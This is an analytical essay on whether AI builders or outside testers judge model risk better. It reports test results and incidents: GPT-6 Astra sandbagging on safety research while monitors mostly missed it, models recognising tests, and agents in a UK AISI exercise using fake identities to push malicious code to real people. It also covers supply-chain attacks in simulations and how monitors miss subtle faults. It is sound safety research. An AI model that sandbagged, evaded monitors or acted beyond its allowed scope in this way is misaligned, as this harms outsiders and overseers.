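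Sandbagging is harder still to rule out, because when OpenAI's testers told Astra to do it, the model could do so without the monitors noticing. Two months after the release, Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that OpenAI had found the model underperforming on safety research, including red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The company's monitors had mostly missed it. Before the release, UK AISI had found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research in the simulations it ran. Here the builder learned more than the outside tester, but only after customers had the model.

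### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave in the way it predicts the testers will reward. OpenAI compares the results of such a test to those from an exam whose questions were in the model's training data.

The company looked for this problem in a simulation. It took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra and Sol each redo the final step. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission or disabling a monitoring system. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol 73. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had shown such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Awareness shown in the written reasoning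 therefore can't explain the improvement, though unwritten awareness still might.

Apollo Research, an independent group that tests models for deception, found much higher rates. In its scenarios, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, against 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo used GPT-5.5 for the comparison because it had no access to Sol's reasoning. Astra otherwise did well. In a simulated research job, it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo warned that these low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because Astra often recognised the tests and Apollo had little time. It tested Astra for three days and could read its reasoning on only two of them.

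Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that treats the people in a scenario as fictional may do things to them that it wouldn't do to real people.

### Reasoning that doesn't show what drives the model

Counting how often a model mentions a test is reliable only if the model writes down what influences its answers. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers added hints to questions to check whether models do this. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach its answer, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

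In OpenAI's standard tests, Astra's written reasoning contained evidence of its own misbehaviour less often than that of the company's earlier models. UK AISI's tests also suggested that the length of task Astra can manage without writing any reasoning may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so its text should still show some of its reasoning on harder tasks. But the company warned that if later models continued the trend, it would soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

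This decline casts some doubt on the Codex result. OpenAI's monitor relied partly on reading the model's reasoning, so a model that reveals less could receive fewer flags without behaving any better. The effect may be small for the most serious flags, because OpenAI's tests indicate that a monitor can usually recognise highly destructive actions without seeing the reasoning. It could be larger for subtle faults, such as a half-hearted attempt at safety research, which look much like honest mistakes.

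### The outside test that went wrong

In July 2026 UK AISI itself put outsiders at risk. Its *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which AI agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs agents acted against real people and organisations outside it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

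UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters developers normally use to block hacking. Evaluators commonly did both at the time to see the most a model could do. But in several runs the institute had also set up the task wrongly, so that no legitimate solution seemed to exist. OpenAI noted in its own account that nobody had told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise live, and its security team noticed unusual traffic only on 28 July, three days after the first of the actions. It admitted it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models became more capable.

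Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%. A builder that had watched the model for months might have foreseen this and warned the testers. But after the breach at Hugging Face and Anthropic's own incidents, the builders' record was no better than the testers'. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) says that a second independent tester reported incidents of its own on the day of UK AISI's disclosure.

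A builder can overlook serious incidents in its own records. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic reported that it first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The scan missed another set of tests with internet access, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic had held that evidence for about seven months when it noticed the tests in August, because it was gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, though no outsider could have run a search on that scale without Anthropic's help.

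Both sides then tried to explain Mythos 5's behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise for UK AISI as a simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They therefore advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model's reasoning treats the setting as fictional. That seems right, because a model that mistakes real people for fictional ones could harm them.

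Better knowledge of the model did not settle every question. Anthropic and UK AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. But according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

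### Two tests of GPT-6 Astra

By August, OpenAI and UK AISI both wanted to know whether Astra would repeat what earlier models had done in July. They disagreed about whether it was an improvement on Sol.

OpenAI built a test from the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which a model must break into a specified program to capture a hidden piece of data. It planted a second copy of the data in the surrounding test system, which was easier to break into but which the model had no authority to attack. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after the planted copy in 48% of cases according to the launch announcement, and in 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort according to OpenAI's card. Astra never went after the planted copy, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately 1.3% of the time.

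UK AISI also tested Astra before its release, and published its full results on 28 September 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) explain the method in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. The team had an AI model write 100 scenarios and ran each one five times. In a typical scenario, Astra took over a hacking exercise in which all earlier attempts had failed and internet access happened to be on. Another AI model simulated the computers and people, so this time nobody real was at risk. The team looked for supply-chain attacks, which are attempts to plant malicious code in software that other people rely on. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that Astra attempted such an attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in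 6.3%. GPT-5.5 never did, but it was tested on a smaller set of scenarios.

Most of the other tests in OpenAI's card favoured Astra, including Apollo's:

| Behaviour | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked a planted target beside a hard hacking task | OpenAI | 48% | 0% |
| Tried to get round an automatic reviewer's refusal | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way round a warning or access block | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
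| Falsified data labels in simulated research | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Tried to plant malicious code in outside software | UK AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

All of these figures can be correct, because the tests used different targets. OpenAI's planted target was part of the test system, while in the institute's scenarios the targets were strangers' software projects on what looked like the open internet. OpenAI had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks, though it says it did not build training exercises to match the planted-target test. Astra may have learned to leave the test system alone without learning to do the same with strangers' projects.

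The institute's researchers designed the scenarios to bring out the behaviour and ran them without OpenAI's cyber filters, which they thought would probably have blocked much of it, so the 29.2% does not estimate how often Astra would attack anyone in ordinary use. They also selected ten of the hundred scenarios because Astra had misbehaved in them most often during early testing, which makes the comparison with Sol somewhat unfair. But those ten can account for at most 10 percentage points of the 23-point gap. Many runs ended before the model had finished an attack, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

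Astra's awareness of being tested could have distorted both results, in opposite directions. OpenAI found that Astra reasoned about grading and monitoring much more in the planted-target exercise than in the simulation of ordinary coding work. Most of this reasoning was about whether the task was deliberately impossible. Such awareness could have made the model look safer than it is. In the institute's scenarios, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated and sometimes spotted errors in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that no real people were involved, the 29.2% would be much weaker evidence of danger. Souly and colleagues think this awareness may explain some of the attacks but still find the behaviour concerning.

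Clearer instructions greatly reduced the attacks. The standard instructions listed the networks Astra could attack, and the public internet wasn't among them. When the researchers added that anything not listed was off limits, attacks in the ten worst scenarios fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Much of the problem was therefore how Astra treated an unstated limit. This is only partly reassuring, because customers routinely leave limits unstated.

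In those ten scenarios, Astra also asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. It always received the same automated reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this as approval in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated. An attentive human supervisor could have refused, so the danger is greatest where an agent works unsupervised.

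### What OpenAI knew on the day of release

OpenAI knew about the attacks before the institute published its September report. Its card includes a section on UK AISI's tests, with attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%), and in 2 of 500 once the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. The contents of the 3 September version list that section, and the log of later changes shows no revision to these results, so the figures were very probably there from the start. The card also describes the fake identities, the requests for permission and the doubts about simulation.

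The rise from 12% to 29.2% is probably due at least partly to the institute making its simulation more realistic after the early rounds. The comparison with Sol was also new in September. On release day, readers of the full card could learn that Astra sometimes attacked outsiders in simulations, but not that it did so more than four times as often as the model it replaced.

OpenAI gave its own result far more prominence than the institute's. The 0% appears in the introduction to the launch announcement, which calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Neither the announcement's discussion of alignment nor the overview at the top of the card mentions the institute's findings. On 9 September, OpenAI expanded the card's warnings about the limits of its tests. The card now states that a rate of zero on two planted services is limited evidence about other tasks.

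OpenAI had some reason to go ahead. Customers would use Astra with filters and monitors that UK AISI had switched off, and several other tests pointed to better behaviour. But OpenAI already had the main outside finding against its claim, so by then it and the institute differed mostly in how much weight they gave the same evidence.

### Where each side knows more

Builders know the most about a model's history. OpenAI could track Astra's control over its reasoning throughout training, and could replay tens of thousands of its employees' real tasks. The replay was fairly realistic. When OpenAI asked another model to pick the original from each pair of transcripts, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An outside tester with three days' access to the finished model can't do anything comparable. Builders also seem better at finding the upper limit of a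 model's abilities, as the Critical rating suggests.

Outside testers have been most useful in finding behaviour that the builder had not thought to test for. UK AISI had just seen agents turn against strangers in its own exercise, and it based its scenarios on that. The work required early access, a version with the filters off and permission to read the model's reasoning, all of which OpenAI provided, but it did not require the weights.

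Neither the builders nor the outside testers could explain why Astra respected one boundary and crossed another. The designers of a jet engine could be expected to answer that kind of question about it, but Astra's builders would have to run more experiments, just like anyone else.

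## Are people worse judges of their own work?

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it gave far more prominence to its own favourable test result than to an unfavourable one from UK AISI. It may have had good reasons to trust its own test more, but it may also have judged its own work too kindly, as people often do. Psychologists and economists have studied this tendency in students, circus performers, accountants and pollution auditors, though not in companies deciding whether to release an AI model.

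### Predicting one's own project

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students at a Canadian university when they would hand in their honours theses. On average, the students expected to need another 34 days. Those who finished took an average of 56 days, and four still hadn't finished two semesters later. Fewer than a third met their prediction. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as poorly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished by that date.

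The planning fallacy is the belief that one's own project will go to plan, despite knowing that most similar projects have run late. The paper *Backward planning* lists studies in which people underestimated how long a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks would take.

The students' predictions were still informative, since those who expected to take longer generally did. The correlation was 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect match. The builders of AI models could similarly be right that one model is riskier than another but too optimistic about both. A correct ranking would not be enough to apply a release threshold, which is a fixed level of risk. If a company understated risks in the same proportion as the students understated time, it would estimate a true risk of 1.6% as 1%. The proportion for AI could be quite different.

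Buehler and colleagues also tested whether observers predict better. Forty-one students predicted when they would finish a computer assignment due in one or two weeks. Each student had three observers, who saw the prediction together with the student's plans, record on similar assignments, or both.

| Who predicted | Average prediction | Actual average | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The students themselves | 5.5 days | 6.8 days | 1.8 days |
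| Observers | 8.5 days | 6.8 days | 2.7 days |

The observers were too pessimistic. Their errors were larger on average than the students', but the difference was not statistically significant. So this study shows that outsiders tend to err in the opposite direction from the students, but not that they judge better.

The direction of the error matters if one kind is worse than the other. The figures in the table imply that the students' predictions averaged 1.55 days of excess optimism and 0.25 days of excess pessimism, while the observers' averaged 0.5 and 2.2. If a day of excess optimism does more than about 1.9 times as much harm as a day of excess pessimism, the observers' predictions do less harm overall. Releasing a dangerous model a month too soon is probably far more than twice as bad as releasing it a month too late. A pessimistic outsider could therefore be the safer judge of such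 a model, even if no more accurate. For a harmless model, the same pessimism would only cause delay.

Observers seem to have thought about the student's past record far more often than the students did. When they wrote down their thoughts, 48% of the observers mentioned it, compared with 2.4% of the students. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) calls the students' approach the inside view, which means predicting from the plan for a particular project and neglecting the statistics of earlier ones. The outside view starts from how similar projects turned out.

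Reminding people of the past may not be enough to correct their optimism. In another of the 1994 experiments, students who first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished were still too optimistic, by about a day. The bias disappeared only when the researchers made students work out how their past experience could apply to their current assignment. Even then, their predictions were no closer on average, because the students were now too pessimistic about as often as they were too optimistic.

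The outside view also needs a suitable set of earlier cases. In an extract published in McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman claims only that a well-chosen set will show roughly where the answer lies. Such a set is hard to find for a model like Astra, the first that OpenAI had rated Critical, but easier to find for narrower questions. For example, anyone who asked in September 2026 whether a test of hacking ability would stay contained could start from that summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI instead of from the test's design.

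### Makers, managers and peers

An outsider who knows the craft may judge work better than one who doesn't. Berg (2016) studied 339 circus professionals. Creators, who devise acts, and managers, who choose among them, forecast how well new acts would do with audiences, and Berg compared their forecasts with the acts' actual success.

Circus creators forecast the success of other people's novel acts more accurately than managers did, but they had no such advantage with their own, according to the summary in *Funded Phd Research*, from Wharton's Baker Retailing Center. CU Management, a trade magazine for credit unions, reports that creators overestimated how well their own videos would do. The managers did no better than people with no circus background, according to Government Executive's *The Best Judge of An Employee's Ideas Isn’t a Boss, but Coworkers* (2016).

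Berg's explanation is that creators practise both having ideas and evaluating them, while managers only evaluate. His laboratory experiment gave this some support. Creators were better at seeing the value of unconventional acts, but they lost their advantage if their own poor ideas had succeeded, presumably because they had learned the wrong lesson from that success. An AI company that released a poorly tested model without mishap could similarly learn the wrong lesson.

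The best judges in the study were peers, who make the same kind of thing but didn't make the work being judged. They know more than a lay observer and are less attached to the work than its creator. For an AI model, the peers would be researchers who have trained or attacked similar models elsewhere. The three successful teams in Anthropic's hidden-goal experiment were in roughly this position.

The result is less encouraging for executives, who usually make the final decision on release and whose role is closest to that of Berg's managers. Berg advised against completely separating creators and managers (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2016), so he would probably want researchers involved in the decision.

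It would be a mistake to lean on the circus too heavily, however.

Berg measured popularity, and someone who can spot an unusual act's appeal may not be able to spot an unusual model's dangers. Peers in AI may also have a stake in the decision. A researcher at a rival company could gain from a delay, and a colleague of the builders from another team may own shares in their company.

### Biases that people can't correct

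*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether people can set aside the interests of whoever they work for. It gave 139 professional auditors five difficult cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company under audit had hired them, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor. Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, and those working for the investor approved them 21% of the time.

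The gap is modest, and on a second measure, the auditors' own valuations, the groups did not differ significantly. But the bias could well be larger with a real client. The cases were hypothetical, so the auditors had no real client to please, and they also had reasons to be strict. The consent form had told them that the study concerned independence and bias, and all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

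Moore and colleagues then ran two experiments, each with 112 paid volunteers instead of auditors. A buyer and a seller negotiated the price of a company, and each had an agent to advise them. Each agent also wrote an estimate of the company's value that only the experimenter saw. Agents earned a bonus if this estimate came close to $14 million, the value set by a panel of eight professors.

In the first of these experiments, sellers' agents privately put the value at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their average estimate was $4.2 million below the professors' figure. In the other experiment, 57% of agents bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were right.

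The researchers had expected agents with more money at stake to be more biased, but found no significant difference. Agents on a flat fee also favoured their own side. Getting to know their clients made no significant difference either. These null results are weak evidence, since the payments were a few dollars and each combination of role and pay had only about nine agents. They can't show that shares worth millions have no effect on an AI company's staff, but they suggest that taking the shares away might not make the staff neutral.

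In the delegation model, the insider knows the truth and exaggerates on purpose. Moore's agents, however, seem to have believed their own estimates. If staff at AI companies are like them, an honest employee could pass on a biased estimate of an AI system's risk, and penalties for lying wouldn't prevent it.

People may also be biased about the rules meant to control conflicts of interest. Carnegie Mellon University describes research in which physicians and financial planners showed bias when judging such rules for their own profession. AI companies write their own safety frameworks, so they could be biased in the same way.

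### The Gujarat audit trial

An outside evaluator still has a conflict of interest if they depend on the builder for work. In Gujarat, India, some industrial plants had to hire outside firms to audit their pollution every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a client.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement. The trial covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, which supports evaluations of development programmes. The researchers moved 233 plants to the new arrangement and left the rest under the old one.

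Under the new system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so auditors could no longer win business by being lenient. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so a bad report on a plant didn't cost them money. Independent agencies then repeated a random selection of the measurements, so an auditor who made up a reading might be caught. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings proved accurate.

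Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), when 59% actually did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a limit. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions.

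The large number of false readings just below the limit suggests that these auditors, unlike Moore's agents, often knew they were wrong. The new system could help with both problems, because repeat measurements deter deliberate lying and an auditor who doesn't depend on the plant has less reason to take its side. But plants in the new system got all the changes at once, so the trial can't show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone.

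India's 2025 national environmental audit rules assign auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India will also need pooled fees and repeat audits, because auditors become lenient when their income depends on keeping clients satisfied.

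AI companies mostly choose their own outside testers and decide how much access to give them. Apollo Research, for example, had three days to test Astra. A tester who hopes to get early access to the next model has some reason to avoid offending the company, even if the company doesn't pay them. Assigning testers at random and paying them from a central fund would weaken that incentive.

Repeating tests of an AI model would be harder than repeating the measurements in Gujarat, where a second team could measure the same chimney against the same limit. Even UK AISI's figure for Astra's attacks more than doubled between rounds, probably in part because its simulations had changed. A second team would need the same model, scenarios and settings before a different result could count against the first tester.

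### Continuing with a project one has approved

A company may also have to decide after release whether to withdraw a model. Psychologists use the term escalation of commitment for people's tendency to put more into a failing project because they chose it themselves.

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman describes working on a team that was writing a school textbook. Its members, including an expert on curricula, each estimated that the work would take about two years. The expert then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the others had taken at least seven years, knowledge the expert hadn't used in making the estimate. The team carried on anyway, which Kahneman calls "irrational perseverance", and took eight years.

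In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) had managers make decisions about a simulated product launch, then gave them strong evidence that it was failing. Many who had approved the launch chose to continue, and giving them better information did little to change this. Bringing in a new decision-maker or committing to a stopping rule in advance helped.

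Other researchers have found little evidence that people favoured their own failing projects. In *Escalation Bias*, Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) ran seven comparisons with 365 people, including repeats of a classic experiment on research spending and new tests on advertising and product design. Escalation of commitment is therefore a weaker argument against the builders as judges than the conflict of interest is. If it does affect AI companies, it would matter most for products they can still withdraw.

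### Do AI companies' staff forecast AI better than outsiders?

The most direct evidence would compare AI forecasts by people inside and outside AI companies. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a regular survey of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations. Most of the panel expected slower progress than leaders of AI companies, who had predicted human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029. The average expert thought 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been closest to a "rapid" scenario.

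The leaders' views may not be typical of people in the industry. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* found statistically significant differences in only 32 of 408 comparisons between the panel's computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists. That is not many more than chance would produce. However, only 20 of the panel's 76 industry members worked for one of five leading AI companies, so these results are limited evidence about the builders in particular.

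A later result suggests that the panel may have been too cautious. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours in April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

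An outsider who underestimates what a model can do may also underestimate the harm it could cause, which would be a dangerous mistake. That is a reason to favour the builders' judgement, but the companies' leaders have sometimes overestimated AI. In December 2024 Elon Musk, who leads xAI, thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, which was too early. Leaders also choose which predictions to make in public, and a bold one can attract investors.

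Expertise in a subject doesn't guarantee better forecasts. In 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. On the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, specialists in these fields and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) were about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. However, the specialists had not necessarily built AI systems themselves.

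Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how accurately AI companies' staff and outsiders forecast AI progress or the risks of particular models. The expert panel tracks its members' accuracy over time, so it could eventually provide a comparison for AI progress, but 20 people from five companies would be a small sample.

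## Can people who know the danger still let it pass?

Even if an AI company's staff estimated a model's risks perfectly, they might not act on what they knew. People let dangers pass for very different reasons. Critics of the builders often point out that people can know about a danger and still be apathetic about it, but many who do nothing care a good deal.

### What counts as apathy

An employee who knows that a model could do serious harm may do nothing because they don't care, but employees who do care may also do nothing. If forty colleagues see the same worrying test result, each may expect somebody else to report it, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Someone who reads hundreds of problem reports a month may sort them by habit and stop picturing what they describe. Other employees fear losing their jobs or the value of their shares, or believe that a rival will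 build the same system anyway. Some have weighed the benefit against the risk and think the release is worth it.

Anyone deciding on a release should weigh its benefits against its risks, and doing so isn't apathy, though they may get the answer wrong. Fear isn't a lack of care either, but it becomes a weaker excuse as the stakes rise, and losing a job is a weak reason to keep quiet about something that could kill thousands of people. Habit and diffusion of responsibility are milder failures of care than indifference, since the person would probably act if they looked harder or were the only one who knew. Resignation is harder to classify. If a rival really would do the same damage, refusing achieves little, so a lot depends on whether the employee has good reason to believe that.

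### Bystanders who do nothing

In the best-known experiment on diffusion of responsibility, *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968), each student sat alone in a small room and discussed college life with others over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One speaker mentioned being prone to seizures and later seemed to have one, choking and begging for help. The researchers varied how many other people the student believed were listening.

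| Other bystanders, as the student believed | Students who had reported the seizure by its end | Average time to report | Chance that at least one bystander would have reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column assumes that bystanders act independently, like the companies in the simplest version of the unilateralist's curse. Under that assumption, four extra witnesses would have made almost no difference to the victim's chances of getting help by the end of the seizure, but they would have delayed it. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone bystanders had acted, while nobody who believed that four others were listening had done so.

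The students who did nothing were still concerned. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still undecided about helping, torn between guilt and the fear of overreacting. Scores on tests of alienation and social responsibility did not predict who helped.

With only 13 students in the top and bottom rows of the table, the exact percentages are unreliable. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people and still found an effect, though a smaller one, of about a third of a standard deviation. It was weaker when the bystanders knew one another and when the emergency was dangerous, perhaps because people recognise a dangerous emergency faster. Staff at an AI company know one another, which should help. But the danger they see may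 be a percentage in a table of test results, which is much easier to misread than a person choking.

Evidence from real streets is more encouraging. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa for *Would I be Helped?*. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened, but at least one stepped in to calm the conflict or help a victim in 90.9% of cases. Each additional bystander raised the odds that someone would intervene by about 10%.

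The camera research is less reassuring about AI companies than it looks. One determined person can often pull two others apart on a street, but when a worried researcher objects to a release, usually only the chief executive or the board can stop it. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* points out that the camera research doesn't explain why some interventions succeed and others fail, and this matters most when someone else has the authority.

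Diffusion of responsibility also occurs at work. In a survey of 132 employees at a large electronics company, along with their managers, people were less willing to raise a problem if they thought their colleagues also knew about it, according to Maryland Smith's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019). Experiments with 163 students and 440 working adults gave the same result. It held even after the researchers allowed for whether people felt safe speaking up and whether they thought it would do any good, so removing fear would not be enough. Insiya Hussain and colleagues, who report this research in *The voice bystander effect*, note that managers can remain unaware of something that everyone below them knows.

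When researchers don't report a danger they know about, it is a serious problem for AI companies, because the executives who decide on a release depend on what the researchers tell them. Having a safety team may even make this worse. *Bystanders’ willingness to assist using automated external defibrillators during cardiac arrest* found that people were less willing to help when they had noticed somebody more competent nearby. Engineers could similarly leave a worrying result to the safety team, which may not have seen it.

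### Choosing not to know

Some people avoid learning about a danger. Kuang, Dana and Weber ran the standard experiment on this in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007). Each player could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. When players knew both payoffs, 26% took the $6.

In another version, players knew their own payoff but not the stranger's. Taking the $6 was equally likely to leave the stranger with $1 or $5, and players could click a button to find out which for free. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports that 44% chose not to click. When taking the $6 left the stranger with $1, 63% of players took it.

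Clicking a button takes a little time and effort, which might have deterred some players. To remove this difference, Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, had players open one of two folders instead. They also arranged the payments so that even the experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what. Of the players who knew the consequences, 22% chose selfishly, compared with 78% of those who could avoid knowing. The experiment had only 54 participants, and half of them made no choice that affected anyone. Across later experiments with about 6,500 people, 40% avoided the information, and generous behaviour fell by about 16 percentage points, compared with 37 in the original experiment.

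The players who knowingly took the extra dollar come closest to plain indifference, though the stakes were tiny. The other selfish players seem to have cared enough to behave well when they couldn't avoid the facts, but not enough to look for them. So these experiments only partly support the critics. Some people behaved selfishly even when they knew the facts, but people behaved considerably better when they knew them than when they could easily avoid them. The experiments give no reason to think that a less informed person would make a better decision about an AI model.

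A company that has tested a model knows the result, but it also chooses which tests to run. Spiekermann argues that people have a duty to find out facts when this is easy and could lead to a better outcome. This duty must be strongest for builders, since they can run tests that nobody else can. Spiekermann also describes a more forgiving explanation of the experiment, which is that some players may think fairness requires a sacrifice only when the harm is certain. This would be a bad rule for AI, where harm is rarely certain. OpenAI did not follow this rule in August 2026, when it restricted work on Astra because it couldn't rule out a Critical rating.

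Sharing a decision can have a similar effect. In another version of the game, two players chose at the same time, and the stranger lost out only if both chose selfishly. Each player was much more likely to choose selfishly than when deciding alone, according to Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006). A release procedure with several stages could have the same weakness. At OpenAI, the testers report to the Safety Advisory Group, which advises the chief executive but can be overruled. Each may assume that the others will catch anything serious, so adding another reviewer could make the existing ones less careful.

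### The Pinto and the ignition switch

Two cases from the car industry involve people who had far more at stake than a dollar. In *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (1992), the management professor Dennis Gioia looked back on his time as Ford's recall coordinator in the early 1970s. The Pinto was a small Ford whose fuel tank could burst and catch fire when the car was hit from behind. Gioia knew about some of these fires and voted with his colleagues against a recall.

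Gioia had joined Ford hoping to change a big company from the inside, so indifference is an unlikely explanation. The essay's explanation is habit. Gioia had many possible defects to follow and had learned to look for problems that occurred often or had an obvious cause in a particular part. The Pinto fires did not at first fit either pattern. Before and after working at Ford, Gioia would have said that the company had a duty to recall the car, but saw no strong obligation to do so while working there.

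People still dispute how dangerous the Pinto was. In 1977 the magazine Mother Jones estimated that fires in Pintos had killed at least 500 people, while the US road safety regulator counted 27 deaths. Ford recalled about 1.5 million cars in 1978. The law professor Gary Schwartz argued in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that the car was about as safe overall as other small cars of its time, though somewhat worse for fires after rear-end crashes. If Schwartz is right, Gioia's vote may have been more defensible than the essay suggests. The essay's account of how a routine can hide a moral question is still useful for AI companies, because a company that tests a new model every few months will also have routines.

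The danger was clearer at General Motors. The company fitted several small cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position when a driver's knee hit the keys, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. GM had reports of stalling for about a decade before it recalled the cars in 2014. It first linked 13 deaths to the switch, and its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

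GM hired a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to investigate. The Valukas report of 2014 describes committee after committee discussing the switch without anyone taking responsibility for it. Mary Barra, the chief executive, told the investigators about the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan and left with no intention of carrying it out. In the "GM salute", people folded their arms and pointed at others to show that the job was someone else's. This is diffusion of responsibility among people who could talk to one another whenever they liked.

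Lack of knowledge was also part of the problem. GM's engineers had classed the stalling as an inconvenience to customers because they didn't realise that it disabled the airbags. A Wisconsin state trooper worked out from one wrecked car the connection that GM had missed despite all its records, and a copy of the trooper's 2007 crash report reached GM's files. But the road safety regulator, also an outsider, considered investigating the airbag failures that year and decided against it, so moving a decision outside the company doesn't guarantee action.

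### Warnings from AI companies' staff

Many people who work on AI have said publicly that they are worried. In *It's about power* (2023), David Gray Widder and colleagues studied the ethical concerns of software engineers more generally, using a survey of 115 people and 21 interviews. The engineers could usually name the problem, but they were held back by insecurity about their own position, their employers' incentives and a lack of power to change anything. Three studies by Elizabeth Morrison and colleagues, as described by NYU Stern, similarly found that employees who felt powerless were more likely to keep important concerns to themselves.

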